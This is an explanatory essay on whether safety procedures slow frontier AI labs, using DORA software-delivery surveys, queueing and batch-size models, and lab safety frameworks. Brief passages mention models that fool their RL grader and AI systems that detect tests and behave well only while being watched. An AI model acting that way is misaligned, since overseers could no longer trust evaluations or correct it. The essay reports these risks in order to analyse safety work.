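# Does rigorous safety process slow frontier AI development?

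## What safety process means at an AI lab, and how speed is measured

AI labs are companies that train large general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day. Safety process means the procedures a lab uses to find and limit harm before and after it releases a model: testing for dangerous abilities, code review, approvals, monitoring how people use the model, staged release and incident response. AI companies and their critics commonly assume that all of it slows development.

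The strongest version of the assumption is that every check uses staff, computing power or calendar time that the lab could have spent on its next model, while a rival that skips the check keeps those resources. On this view, when capabilities grow quickly, a few weeks can decide who leads, so the careful lab must drop the check or fall behind and have little say in how anyone else builds AI. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), saying that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the developers with "the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

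Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a non-profit safety lab, starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety efforts inside the companies do not slow the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model "easier to ship". In practice, a lab's safety procedures differ greatly in how much time and effort they take, and when, a distinction missing from both arguments.

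### How a lab makes a model, and where safety process enters

In pretraining, the first stage, the lab trains a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. Much of the safety process at this stage concerns security around the training run. Anyone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the model, so labs restrict access to them. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) describes planned controls that require several people to authorise access to the weights, make that access temporary, and mandate code review for production code. Tests for dangerous abilities can also begin during training.

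Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and receives a reward when it succeeds. The model learns whatever earns the reward, which can include fooling the grader, so safety staff want to examine the training run as well as the resulting model. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs, partly for training data or methods that conflict with its published account of how Claude should behave. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that outside evaluators with employee-like access examine training pipelines as well as finished models.

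Evaluation overlaps with training and continues after it. Staff measure what the model can do and how it tends to behave. They try to draw out its full ability (elicitation), because underestimating it would make the model seem safer than it is. Red-teamers act as attackers and try to get around its safeguards.

The lab uses the results to apply its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the frameworks set capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help with a chemical or biological weapon to people with no more than a basic technical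 background.

In OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Of the twelve companies, nine had set conditions for halting deployment plans and eight for halting development. Those counts predate a change in Anthropic's policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older policy included a commitment to pause development. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. It can still choose to pause.

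At release, the lab puts the model on its servers with safeguards around it. Anthropic planned four layers in 2024:

- access controls, which adjust the safeguards to the type of user
- classifiers, smaller models that read requests and answers as they pass and can block them
- slower classifiers that go over the same material again afterwards
- a procedure for finding and closing jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get past the other layers.

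Safety work continues after release, because the lab issues new versions, adjusts the model's standing instructions and retrains the classifiers. Each update has its own checks. A fix for a new jailbreak, for instance, has to go out quickly, but staff must still test it against old jailbreaks.

### Seven kinds of procedure

The procedures at these stages fall into seven kinds, which differ mainly in who or what has to wait.

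| Kind | What happens | Example | What waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Software tests a change and blocks it or raises a warning | A scan of every incoming software package | The change, often only for minutes |
| Peer review | A colleague reads the change before it goes in | Code review on production code | The change, until the colleague has time |
| External approval | People outside the team that made the change sign it off | A security team's review of new infrastructure | The change, until the outsiders decide |
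| Staged release | A small group gets the new version first | A trial with selected customers | Most users |
| Monitoring | People or software watch the system while it trains or runs | Classifiers that reread conversations afterwards | Nothing, unless an alarm goes off |
| Incident response | Staff contain a failure, repair it and look for the cause | Closing a jailbreak | The responders' other work |
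| Outright pause | The lab stops training or release until it has met some condition | A halt to a training run after worrying behaviour | Everything that depends on the run |

"External" here means outside the team, so the approver may work at the same lab. Review by another company counts as external approval only if the lab has to wait for the verdict. A procedure's name does not determine whether it is an automated check or an external approval. An evaluation that runs overnight and reports a score is an automated check. If a committee must then meet to discuss the score, the lab has added an external approval, and waiting for the meeting may cause more delay than the test.

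Pauses are the rarest of the seven, but they do happen. Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in November 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and OpenAI halted training the same year.

### Four meanings of "slow"

People who say that safety process slows a lab may mean any of four things. A finished change may take longer to reach production (longer lead time). Fewer changes may get through each month (lower throughput). The next model may come out later. Or the lab may take longer, over months and years, to discover better methods and build more capable systems (slower research progress).

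These can come apart, even the first two. Suppose a team finishes 20 changes a day, and a new rule makes each change wait two days for a reviewer. Lead time rises by two days. Throughput, after a dip in the first two days, returns to 20 a day, because as many changes leave the queue as enter it. The team simply has 40 more changes in progress than before. In general, over a steady period,

changes in progress = throughput × lead time.

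Throughput falls permanently only if the reviewers cannot keep up. If 20 changes arrive each day and reviewers can handle 15, only 15 get through and the queue grows by five a day.

The release date depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when the project finishes. A three-week safety evaluation doesn't delay the launch if it runs alongside a four-week product test, but it adds three weeks if it starts after the test ends. An ordinary bug fix reaches users just as quickly in either case.

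Research progress can slow even when the other three measures do not. Monitoring may not delay any changes or launches, but it uses chips that researchers could otherwise use for experiments. A pause can have the reverse effect. It delays the release, but research may progress faster overall if staff use the time to find a fault that would have spoiled the next several runs. Automated tests often have a similar but smaller effect, adding a few minutes to each change but preventing some broken experiments.

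Deadlines can make safety tests worse, and Anthropic offers a small example. Its first policy called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late because staff were improving the elicitation, and it later lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The longer interval means fewer interruptions and probably better tests, but it also allows more change between tests.

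Slower development is the goal for some people. Amodei wants the capabilities of frontier models to grow more slowly so that work on risk can keep up, and says that this does not mean halting training. His request concerns the pace of research, so a lab could comply fully and still deploy every bug fix within an hour.

### DORA's five measures

Software engineering has standard measures for the first two meanings from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that grew out of surveys of software teams in 2013 and joined Google Cloud in 2018. For more than a decade, DORA has used such measures to study whether teams that deliver quickly also deliver reliably. The definitions below follow DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). A deployment means putting a change into production, the live system that users depend on.

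| Measure | Definition | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Time from a developer's committing a change to the shared code record until the change is in production | Throughput |
| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a period, or the time between them | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that fails and needs immediate attention | Throughput |
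| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate attention, usually a reversal or a quick repair | Instability |
| Rework rate | Share of deployments that nobody planned and that an incident in production made necessary | Instability |

If a team deploys 200 times in a month and ten of those deployments need immediate repair or reversal, its change fail rate is 5 per cent. If 16 of the 200 are unplanned fixes for problems in production, its rework rate is 8 per cent. The two rates differ because one bad change can need several fixes and some faults are discovered long after the deployment that caused them.

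DORA's list of measures has changed over the years, which matters when comparing old results with new ones. Harvey (2026) recounts in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that the 2014 study began with four measures but dropped change fail rate from its definition of performance because it did not correlate well enough with the other three. Change fail rate returned in 2015. In 2023 DORA narrowed recovery time to failures caused by a change, which excludes events such as a power cut at a data centre. It added rework rate in 2024, after the researchers came to see change fail rate as a proxy for how much repair work a team has to do. DORA now counts recovery time as a measure of throughput rather than stability.

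DORA also warns that all five metrics measure outcomes and don't show what caused them. A team may deploy rarely because its code is tangled, its approvals are bureaucratic or its people are exhausted, and its deployment frequency would look the same in each case. The metrics also don't measure the pace of research or when a model is released, so an AI lab could score well on all five and still release its flagship model six months late.

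### How far evidence from software carries over

Results from other software teams are probably a fair guide to the everyday changes that AI lab staff make, because most of these are changes to software: training code, data pipelines, servers and classifiers. AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*), so there is more and more of it to check. Many of the security measures that Anthropic published in 2024, such as mandatory code review, automatic patching and scans of third-party packages, are ones a bank might also use. DORA holds that its measures suit any application or service, whatever the underlying technology.

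Software teams limit the damage from failures by releasing a little at a time and undoing whatever breaks. A lab cannot split a large pretraining run into hundreds of independent releases. Staff can go back to a saved copy of the model, but they lose the computing time spent since that copy, and some faults show only near the end. A check before the run starts is therefore more valuable than its equivalent in ordinary software, but a halt partway through is also more disruptive.

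Change fail rate covers failures that are common enough to count and mild enough to repair, which leaves out rare, severe harms. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before quitting in 2026, wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that the stakes of the inevitable failures are growing. Before each release, he would rather see redundant safeguards and "careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). If some failures allow no second attempt, quick recovery cannot replace prevention, and a falling rate of ordinary failures is little evidence that catastrophic ones are becoming less likely.

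Some failures don't show up in any test. This happens with ordinary software too, but rarely because the program has detected the test and behaved well for it. Anthropic concedes that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. If they do, passing a test will be weaker evidence of safety, and automated checks, usually the quickest of the seven kinds, will be less useful. Labs would have to rely more on slower methods, such as studying a model's internal workings or bringing in outside reviewers, and software teams have little experience of how long those take.

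The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises a broader doubt in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but does not accept that operational excellence and moderate caution will make the risks of much more powerful systems acceptable. His objection concerns how much safety the procedures provide, whereas the evidence from software is mainly about how much time they take.

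## Why a check can save time or cost it

A check takes time on every change but saves time only on changes that would otherwise have failed. Its effect on a team's speed depends on how often changes fail, how many of those failures the check prevents and how long each would have taken to repair.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a check takes g hours per change. Changes fail with probability p₀ without the check and p₁ with it, and each failure costs L hours in repair and lost work. The expected cost per change is p₀L without the check and g + p₁L with it, so the check saves time when

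g < (p₀ − p₁) × L.

If a team loses 20 hours to each failure, a half-hour check that lowers the failure rate from 10 to 5 per cent saves one hour per change on average, for a net gain of half an hour. A three-hour wait for a signature that prevents no failures saves no time, so the team loses three hours on every change.

Manufacturers have a rule similar to this one. In 1986 the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed that a factory inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and inspect none if the share is lower. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but notes that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess because it is mostly damage to the company's reputation.

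Deming's rule assumes that inspection catches every defect, which few software checks do. If a check catches only a share d of failures, it saves time when the failure rate p₀ is greater than g/(dL). For a half-hour check that catches half of all failures and saves 20 hours for each one caught, the threshold is a failure rate of 5 per cent. The check is therefore worthwhile on a change with a 10 per cent chance of failing. On a documentation correction with a 1 per cent chance, it takes 30 minutes and saves only six on average. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, recommends independent analysis, extra tests and a trial release for a risky change, and far less for a documentation change. DORA likewise lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake in approval processes.

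The time a check takes is easy to underestimate. *Beyond Code Generation* reports that the author of an average change at Google spends about 60 minutes of active work getting it through review, not counting the reviewer's time. If each failure takes 20 hours to repair, review has to lower the failure rate by five percentage points to save as much time as the author spends on it. Review also spreads knowledge of the code and keeps it maintainable, but the condition doesn't include these benefits. False alarms add to g as well. If the half-hour check in the first example wrongly stops one change in ten, and each false alarm takes five hours to clear, g doubles to an hour and the gain disappears.

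L depends on when someone finds the fault. Baudin describes how a bad part disrupts assembly if it gets past the receiving dock, may force workers to take apart a finished product if it gets past assembly, and may hurt a customer if it reaches the market. In *Understanding the Magic of Lean Product Development* (2011), Donald Reinertsen, a product development consultant, uses a lottery to show the value of learning early. A ticket costs $2 and pays $200 for the right two-digit number, so a player who picks both digits at once breaks even on average. Reinertsen calculates that a player who pays $1 for the first digit and learns whether it is right before deciding on the second saves 90 cents on average, because nine times in ten the first digit is wrong and there is no reason to go on. A lab saves time in the same way when a one-hour test rules out a model that would have failed a week-long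 evaluation.

### Batch size

Teams often release changes in groups, and a costly approval step encourages larger groups. If each change independently has a 2 per cent chance of failing, a release of n changes fails with probability

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is about 10 per cent for five changes and 64 per cent for 50. The code in the larger release is no worse. Fifty changes contain one faulty change on average, whether they go out together or in ten releases of five. With small releases, though, the engineers usually have five suspects to search and the other 45 changes are already in use. With one large release they have 50 suspects, and everything waits. The team's change fail rate also goes up, because DORA counts failures per deployment, so merging releases makes a team look less reliable even if its code is exactly as good as before.

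Real changes also interfere with one another. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) measured this at the ride-hailing company Uber. When two pending changes touched the same part of the code, there was a 5 per cent chance of a conflict that testing each one separately could not reveal. With 16 such changes, the chance was 40 per cent. Before one launch of Uber's app for riders, developers added hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its own tests, but together they made the app perform much worse. Engineers spent several hours narrowing down which changes were responsible, and had to stop everyone else from adding code in the meantime. A blockage like that can make up most of L. If 100 developers lose two hours each, the failure has taken up 200 hours before anyone repairs it.

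Batching can still save test runs. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023) points out that when 50 changes need the same tests, one run can replace 50, although a failed run means further tests to find the culprit, the change that caused the failure. Mozilla tests the Firefox browser for performance losses in batches of anywhere from a handful to several dozen changes. Only about 1 per cent of changes cause such a loss. In *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection*, Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski (2026) simulated a different policy on past Firefox changes, testing those a model rated riskier sooner and in smaller batches. This policy needed 32.4 per cent fewer test runs and shortened the longest search for a culprit by 26.2 per cent. The model's risk predictions were far from accurate, so even a rough ranking of changes by risk seems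 useful.

Inventory theory gives a formula for the batch size that costs least:

Q* = √(2DF/h).

Suppose a team finishes D changes a week and releases them in batches of Q. Each release takes a fixed F hours, including its approval, so the team spends DF/Q hours a week on releases. If changes finish at a steady rate, an average of Q/2 are waiting at any time. The team loses h hours for each week a finished change waits, so it loses hQ/2 hours a week to waiting. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, and Q* is the batch size at which that happens.

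If a team finishes 50 changes a week, spends four hours on each release and loses one hour for every change that waits a week, it should release 20 changes at a time. If a new approval procedure raises F, the fixed time per release, from four hours to 16, the best batch size doubles to 40, because the formula takes the square root of F. The average wait for a release also doubles, from one working day to two. At a 2 per cent failure rate per change, the chance that a release fails rises from 33 to 55 per cent. So even though the team has chosen the best batch size, its releases fail more often unless the approvers catch enough faults to make up for the larger batches.

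The formula leaves out the time lost to failures, which also grows with the batch, so the best batch size is smaller than the formula gives. In the four-hour example, about one change a week is faulty. If each fault wastes half an hour for every change in its release, the best batch size falls from 20 changes to about 14.

DORA describes a vicious cycle that follows from this. Managers respond to a failure by adding approvals, lead times and batches grow, and the larger releases bring more instability, which seems to call for still more approvals. Schuchert's list of the principles in Reinertsen's book on product development includes the "batch size death spiral", in which large batches lead to larger ones. Teams can break the cycle by making each release less work to check. Cutting F to a quarter halves the best batch size. But DORA's *Working in small batches* warns that a team that works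 in small steps and then regroups them for testing loses much of the benefit, because it again learns of faults late.

In *Six Myths of Product Development* (Harvard Business Review, 2012), Thomke and Reinertsen describe software companies that went from testing large batches every 90 days to testing small ones several times a day. They also describe a maker of computer peripherals that cut its software testing cycle from 48 months to 2.5 months and had a third fewer defects. They are consultants reporting their own examples, and they call the peripherals company's results exceptional.

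An AI lab can release classifier updates a few at a time, but a full round of dangerous-capability tests takes a lot of work however few changes it covers, so labs have reason to run fewer rounds with more changes between them. When Anthropic doubled the interval between its evaluations to avoid rushed tests, it also doubled the batch of changes each round covered. The formula would give that increase if the fixed work per round had quadrupled.

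### Queues for reviewers and evaluators

A review that takes two hours can hold up a change for a week if the reviewer is busy. In the simplest model in queueing theory, changes arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order of arrival, and review times vary widely around their average. If ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, the average wait before a review begins is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a review. A reviewer can't use a quiet Monday to review changes that will arrive on Thursday, and the less spare time the reviewer has, the longer a backlog takes to clear.

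| Share of time busy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, five reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 review length | 0.05 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 3.5 |
| 98% | 49 | 9.5 |

Suppose a lab has one specialist who evaluates biological risks, and each evaluation takes two hours. When the specialist is busy 80 per cent of the time, a request waits eight hours on average, or one working day. At 95 per cent, it waits 38 hours, nearly a working week. The specialist does 19 per cent more evaluations, but the wait is almost five times as long. Each evaluation still takes two hours and is no more thorough.

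Five reviewers who can stand in for one another do much better, as the last column shows. If the five are specialists who can't do each other's work, each has a separate queue, and the figures for one reviewer apply to each. Safety evaluation at a lab may be closer to this case, since an expert on pathogens can't easily take over a test of hacking ability. The wait also depends on how much arrivals and review times vary. By a standard approximation, halving the variation in both cuts the wait to a quarter, whereas a rush of requests just before a launch lengthens it.

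Managers tend to run their teams far too close to full load. In Reinertsen's surveys of people on executive courses, the average product-development manager kept staff more than 98 per cent busy. The Harvard Business Review article also describes a drug company whose scientists waited three to four months for animal tests that took little more than a week, because the company judged the testing department by how fully it used its resources. The article's remedies include judging such a department by how fast it returns results, adding capacity wherever load reaches 70 per cent, and limiting the number of active projects.

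AI coding tools have made the problem worse for human reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output of merged changes with AI. After ten months, output per developer had approached the target and the number of changes per reviewer had doubled. In the simple model, doubling a reviewer's load from 45 to 90 per cent makes people wait eleven times as long, and a reviewer who started above 50 per cent can never catch up. At this company, reviewers looked less closely and increasingly approved changes without comment, while automated review came to cover more changes than human review did.

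The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat. The automated reviewers may have caught what people had caught before, or the human reviews may have been preventing few reversals. Either way, a reviewer who approves everything doesn't lower the failure rate, so waiting for that approval only adds delay.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one developer said that producing five changes a day was possible, but that handling review comments and putting builds back in the queue took far more time than before. *Beyond Code Generation* argues that requiring a person to read every line limits output to what people can read.

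Automated tests can create queues too, but a company can often shorten those with more computing power. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 changes arrive in a day and are tested one at a time for 30 minutes each, the last change waits more than 20 days. Uber uses software that predicts which waiting changes will pass. It tests many changes at once, assuming that the earlier ones will succeed, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Uber pays for some wasted test runs but still allows no change into the shared code until its tests have passed.

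### Hours of work and days of delay

The g in the break-even condition can mean hours of labour or calendar time, and the two can differ greatly. Four people might work a total of 400 hours on an evaluation without delaying a launch. A signature takes a minute, but it can delay a launch by two weeks if the only person who can sign is away that long.

Whether a check delays a launch depends on its slack, which is how long it can slip without moving the launch date. In the earlier example, a three-week evaluation runs alongside a four-week product test, so the evaluation has one week of slack. Four days in a queue would not change the launch date, but two weeks would delay it by one week. Finishing the evaluation in a single week would not bring the launch forward, because the product test would still take four. Even when the launch date doesn't change, the evaluation takes up time the evaluators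 could have spent on other work.

A failed evaluation can quickly use up the slack. Suppose the evaluators find a serious fault at the end of the third week, and staff need a week to repair it and three more to repeat the tests. The work now takes seven weeks and the launch is three weeks late. Testing an unfinished version of the model might have revealed the fault in time, but not any faults that later training introduced.

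A check on the critical path breaks even when the days it saves on average equal the days it takes. For example, a 60-day training run might have a 4 per cent chance of a fault that appears halfway through and forces a restart, wasting 30 days. A one-day check beforehand that catches every such fault would save 1.2 days on average, bringing the expected finish forward by 0.2 days. If the check caught only half of these faults, it would save 0.6 days on average and delay the expected finish by 0.4 days.

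A lab needs a common unit to compare labour with delay, and Reinertsen recommends the effect on a product's lifetime profit. Among his clients, intuitive estimates of the cost of delay typically differed by a factor of 50, while estimates made after some ordinary analysis differed by a factor of two. Claims that a three-week evaluation would cost a lab too much are similarly doubtful unless someone has calculated the lost profit.

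### When failures are hidden, permanent or someone else's problem

All of these calculations assume that someone notices each failure, that the team can undo it, and that whoever puts resources into the check also suffers the consequences of the failure. These assumptions are roughly true for a bug in a payroll system, but often not for the harms that most worry people about frontier AI.

A team cannot count failures that nobody notices, so a check that prevents them appears to achieve nothing. A lab can also overestimate a check if a model behaves well only because it has detected the test, since the lab may credit the test with preventing failures that the test missed.

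The condition also applies only if the failure rate is known and fairly stable. The quality engineer Emmanuel Papadakis explains that Deming's rule assumes the manufacturer monitors its process continuously and excludes batches made while that process was out of control. A lab that trains a new and more capable model every few months has no such steady process, and it has few past releases from which to estimate a failure rate. Laplace's classic rule, which Baudin applies to deliveries of car parts, starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After ten releases without a disaster, the rule gives a 1 in 12 chance of one at the next release. The starting assumption is crude, and few people would accept that number, but ten good releases are too few to correct it much. By the same rule, it would take nearly 1,000 to bring the estimate down to 1 in 1,000.

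Checking beforehand is less worthwhile when a failure can be undone. If automatic reversal cuts the time lost to a failure from 20 hours to two, the check in the first example takes half an hour per change but saves only six minutes, so the team should drop it. The Harvard Business Review article argues that tolerating early mistakes can be the better strategy, as long as people try again quickly and learn from what went wrong.

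Some harms can't be undone, such as the theft of a model's weights or deaths in an attack that a model helped to plan. For these harms, L has no natural limit, so almost any check can meet the condition. If a disaster would do harm equivalent to losing ten million hours of work, a check that takes 1,000 hours is worth doing if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than 1 in 10,000. A lab can't tell from its own records whether a check has lowered the probability that much, so the decision has to rest on an argument about how the disaster could happen and whether the check would interrupt it. Waiting before an irreversible step can also be valuable in itself, but only if people might learn something in the meantime that would change the decision.

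A failure may also harm people outside the lab that runs the check. Suppose a check takes 200 hours and lowers the chance of a serious failure from 2 to 1 per cent. The failure would set the lab back the equivalent of 5,000 hours and everyone else 95,000. On average, the check saves the lab only 50 of the 200 hours it spends, but it saves 1,000 hours when everyone's losses are counted. Any equally effective check that takes between 50 and 1,000 hours is therefore worth running for society but not for the lab. Outsiders can also lose from a check if it delays a useful product, and counting that loss narrows the gap. A lab may still run such a check out of conscience or fear of regulators, though rivals that skip it will put pressure on the lab to do the same.

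Software delivery metrics will not show this gap. If the lab drops the check, it will appear to have improved, because its lead time falls and its change fail rate stays the same unless the harm outside the lab happens to force a repair.

Liability law is meant to shift some of the loss from the people harmed to whoever could have prevented it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence that closely resembles the break-even condition: a party is at fault if the burden of a precaution was smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the lab in the example had to compensate everyone it hurt, it would count all 100,000 hours in its own calculation and run the check. This works only if the victims can trace the harm to the lab and the lab can pay. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can lose only $10 billion, so even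 under strict liability its owners bear at most a hundredth of the loss.

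## What surveys of software teams found

In principle, a check can save time or waste it, so researchers have to study real teams to learn which kinds of check tend to save time. The best-known attempt is DORA's annual survey, which asks people who build and run software how their teams work and how well their releases go. DORA has repeatedly found that teams that deliver quickly also tend to have fewer failures. It has also found that teams that need external approval tend to deliver more slowly, with no sign that fewer of their changes fail.

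### How answers become performance levels

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) gives the fullest account of the approval result. Almost 1,000 people took part in that year's survey, most of them engineers or managers. About half worked in North America, and the largest industries were technology (38 per cent) and financial services (12 per cent). Respondents chose from a list of ranges to describe the main application or service they worked on. The ranges for lead time ran from less than an hour to more than six months, and those for change fail rate ran from 0–15 per cent to 76–100 per cent.

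DORA then ran a cluster analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with similar answers. The researchers name the groups that emerge, usually elite, high, medium and low performers. They do not decide in advance how many groups there will be or how fast a team must be to join the top one. A team can therefore drop a level without getting worse if other teams improve. The industry analyst Stephens (2024) points out in *DORA Report 2024* that no elite group emerged in 2022.

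Working practices are harder to quantify, so DORA measures each one through statements that respondents agree or disagree with. For instance, a team has a clear approval process if its members feel confident of getting a change through in good time and know every step from "submitted" to "accepted". If the answers to related statements rise and fall together, the researchers combine them into one score and test whether teams with higher scores also perform better.

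### Fast teams and their failures

The 2019 answers fell into four groups.

| Level | Share of respondents | Lead time | Deployment frequency | Time to restore service | Change fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 20% | Less than a day | Several times a day | Less than an hour | 0–15% |
| High | 23% | A day to a week | Daily to weekly | Less than a day | 0–15% |
| Medium | 44% | A week to a month | Weekly to monthly | Less than a day | 0–15% |
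| Low | 12% | One to six months | Monthly to twice a year | A week to a month | 46–60% |

The elite teams had the lowest change fail rate and the slowest teams had by far the highest, the opposite of what would be expected if speed usually reduced stability. DORA had seen the same pattern for six years in a row and concluded that speed and stability "enable each other".

The multiples that DORA publishes for these groups are rough. For example, it calculated that elite teams' lead times were 106 times faster than the low group's by using 24 hours for the elite group and 2,555 hours, halfway between one month and six, for the low group. Its figure of 2,604 times faster for restoring service is wrong, because it counted a month as 5,040 hours, which is 30 weeks. With the 730-hour month that DORA used for lead times, the multiple is about 449.

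Most of the difference in failures is also between the low group and the other three. The typical answer in each of the top three groups was 0–15 per cent. The elite group's average was significantly better than those of the high and medium groups, which did not differ significantly from each other, even though the high group took days to release a change and the medium group took weeks. DZone's *The 2023 DevOps Performance Clusters* (2023) shows a clearer progression for the 2023 survey, with change fail rates of 64, 15, 10 and 5 per cent from low to elite. But the low and medium groups that year had the same ranges for lead time and deployment frequency, so speed can't explain why the low group failed four times as often.

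A fast team can have a low change fail rate and still have more failures than a slow team, because it deploys far more often. By DORA's estimates for 2019, an elite team deployed 1,460 times a year and 7.5 per cent of deployments failed, or about 110. A low performer deployed seven times and 53 per cent failed, or about four. The elite team repaired each failure within an hour, so it spent at most 110 hours a year with something broken, while the low performer's four failures lasted between 600 and 2,700 hours in total. The elite team's record is better for a company that can repair everything it breaks. An AI lab that fears a failure it can't undo has to consider both the number of failures and their length, unless smaller releases also make the worst failures less likely.

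### Approval from outside the team

Many companies require a committee, called a change advisory board, or a senior manager to approve any significant change to their software. Supporters argue that this makes systems more stable and point out that it has been normal for decades. Critics argue that lighter approval gives faster feedback and better results. DORA tested both views in 2019.

Respondents whose organisations had this kind of formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, but more than two-thirds of them were not low performers. Only 12 per cent of all respondents were, and the share among those without formal approval must have been lower still, so the share among those with it was at most about 31 per cent. The low group contained only about 120 people, and the statistical link between approval and performance was weaker than most of the others in DORA's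 model, though still significant at the 5 per cent level.

Slower delivery might be worthwhile if it meant fewer failures, so DORA looked for a link between formal approval and lower change fail rates. It found no evidence of one. Its data did support one part of the vicious cycle it describes, the link between extra approvals and larger, less reliable releases, but DORA doesn't report the size of this effect.

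*Accelerate* (2018), a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, had already reported this result, drawing on the surveys of 2014 to 2017. External approval was associated with slower delivery and had no link to change fail rates, while teams that relied on peer review did better. DORA's 2019 report describes earlier research as having found formal approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which, taken literally, would mean that approval was associated with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, since the report cites the same 2014 survey a few lines later for the absence of any such benefit.

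Understanding the process also mattered. Respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. DORA wants companies to eventually move away from formal external approval. Even without removing any approval steps, though, companies could explain the existing process better and help teams through it, which DORA found is associated with better performance.

DORA still supports controls on changes. It agrees that nobody should be able to write a change and put it into production alone, a rule that payment-card companies and American federal agencies also impose. It recommends that a colleague on the same team approve every change during code review, with a record of who approved what, and that software block changes that cross set limits. For example, a team might block any change that raises its computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has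 approved it. The strongest performers in 2019 had more automated checks, measured by the share of respondents in each group who had automated a given step.

| Automated step | Low | Medium | High | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the software | 64% | 81% | 91% | 92% |
| Unit tests, which check small pieces of code | 57% | 66% | 84% | 87% |
| Acceptance tests, which check that a feature does what users need | 28% | 38% | 48% | 58% |
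| Security tests | 15% | 28% | 25% | 31% |
| Deployment to production | 17% | 38% | 60% | 69% |
| Links to production monitoring | 13% | 23% | 41% | 57% |

Rehearsing for disasters also takes time, but organisations that acted on what they learned from such exercises were 1.4 times more likely to be in the elite group. Peer review can slow delivery. The top group's lead time rose from less than an hour in 2018 to between an hour and a day in 2019, and DORA suggested that heavier code review and approval might be the reason.

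DORA's current guidance still includes outside scrutiny, and advises teams to flag high-risk changes early so that they get more of it. Advisory boards would stop approving individual changes and focus on coordination and process improvement. They would still weigh in on decisions that need senior people, such as whether to reach the market sooner or take less risk. At an AI lab, the decision to release a model with a dangerous capability is plainly one of these. Routine fixes to a classifier are closer to the changes for which DORA recommends peer review.

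### Slower teams that failed less

The match between speed and stability broke down in part in DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024), which drew on nearly 3,000 responses.

| Level | Share of respondents | Lead time | Deployment frequency | Change fail rate | Recovery time after a failed deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 19% | Less than a day | Several times a day | 5% | Less than an hour |
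| High | 22% | A day to a week | Daily to weekly | 20% | Less than a day |
| Medium | 35% | A week to a month | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Less than a day |
| Low | 25% | One to six months | Monthly to twice a year | 40% | A week to a month |

The medium group was slower than the high group but had half its change fail rate. DORA ranked the faster group higher, but concedes that whether frequent deployment matters more than a low failure rate depends on the application and, above all, on what its users expect. If DORA had ranked the groups by failures, teams that took up to a month to release a change would have come second.

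DORA maintains that throughput and stability are correlated "within all four clusters". Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, made the same point to Stephens and said the surprise came from comparing the groups with each other. A similar result appeared in 2016, when medium performers had a higher change fail rate than low performers. In 2024, more than half of the teams performed differently on throughput than on stability, and DORA now scores the two separately.

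In 2025 DORA replaced the four levels with seven team profiles, which also account for burnout, friction at work and how well the product does. Two of the profiles, each covering 20 per cent of respondents, combine above-average speed with stable systems. DORA treats these teams as evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth".

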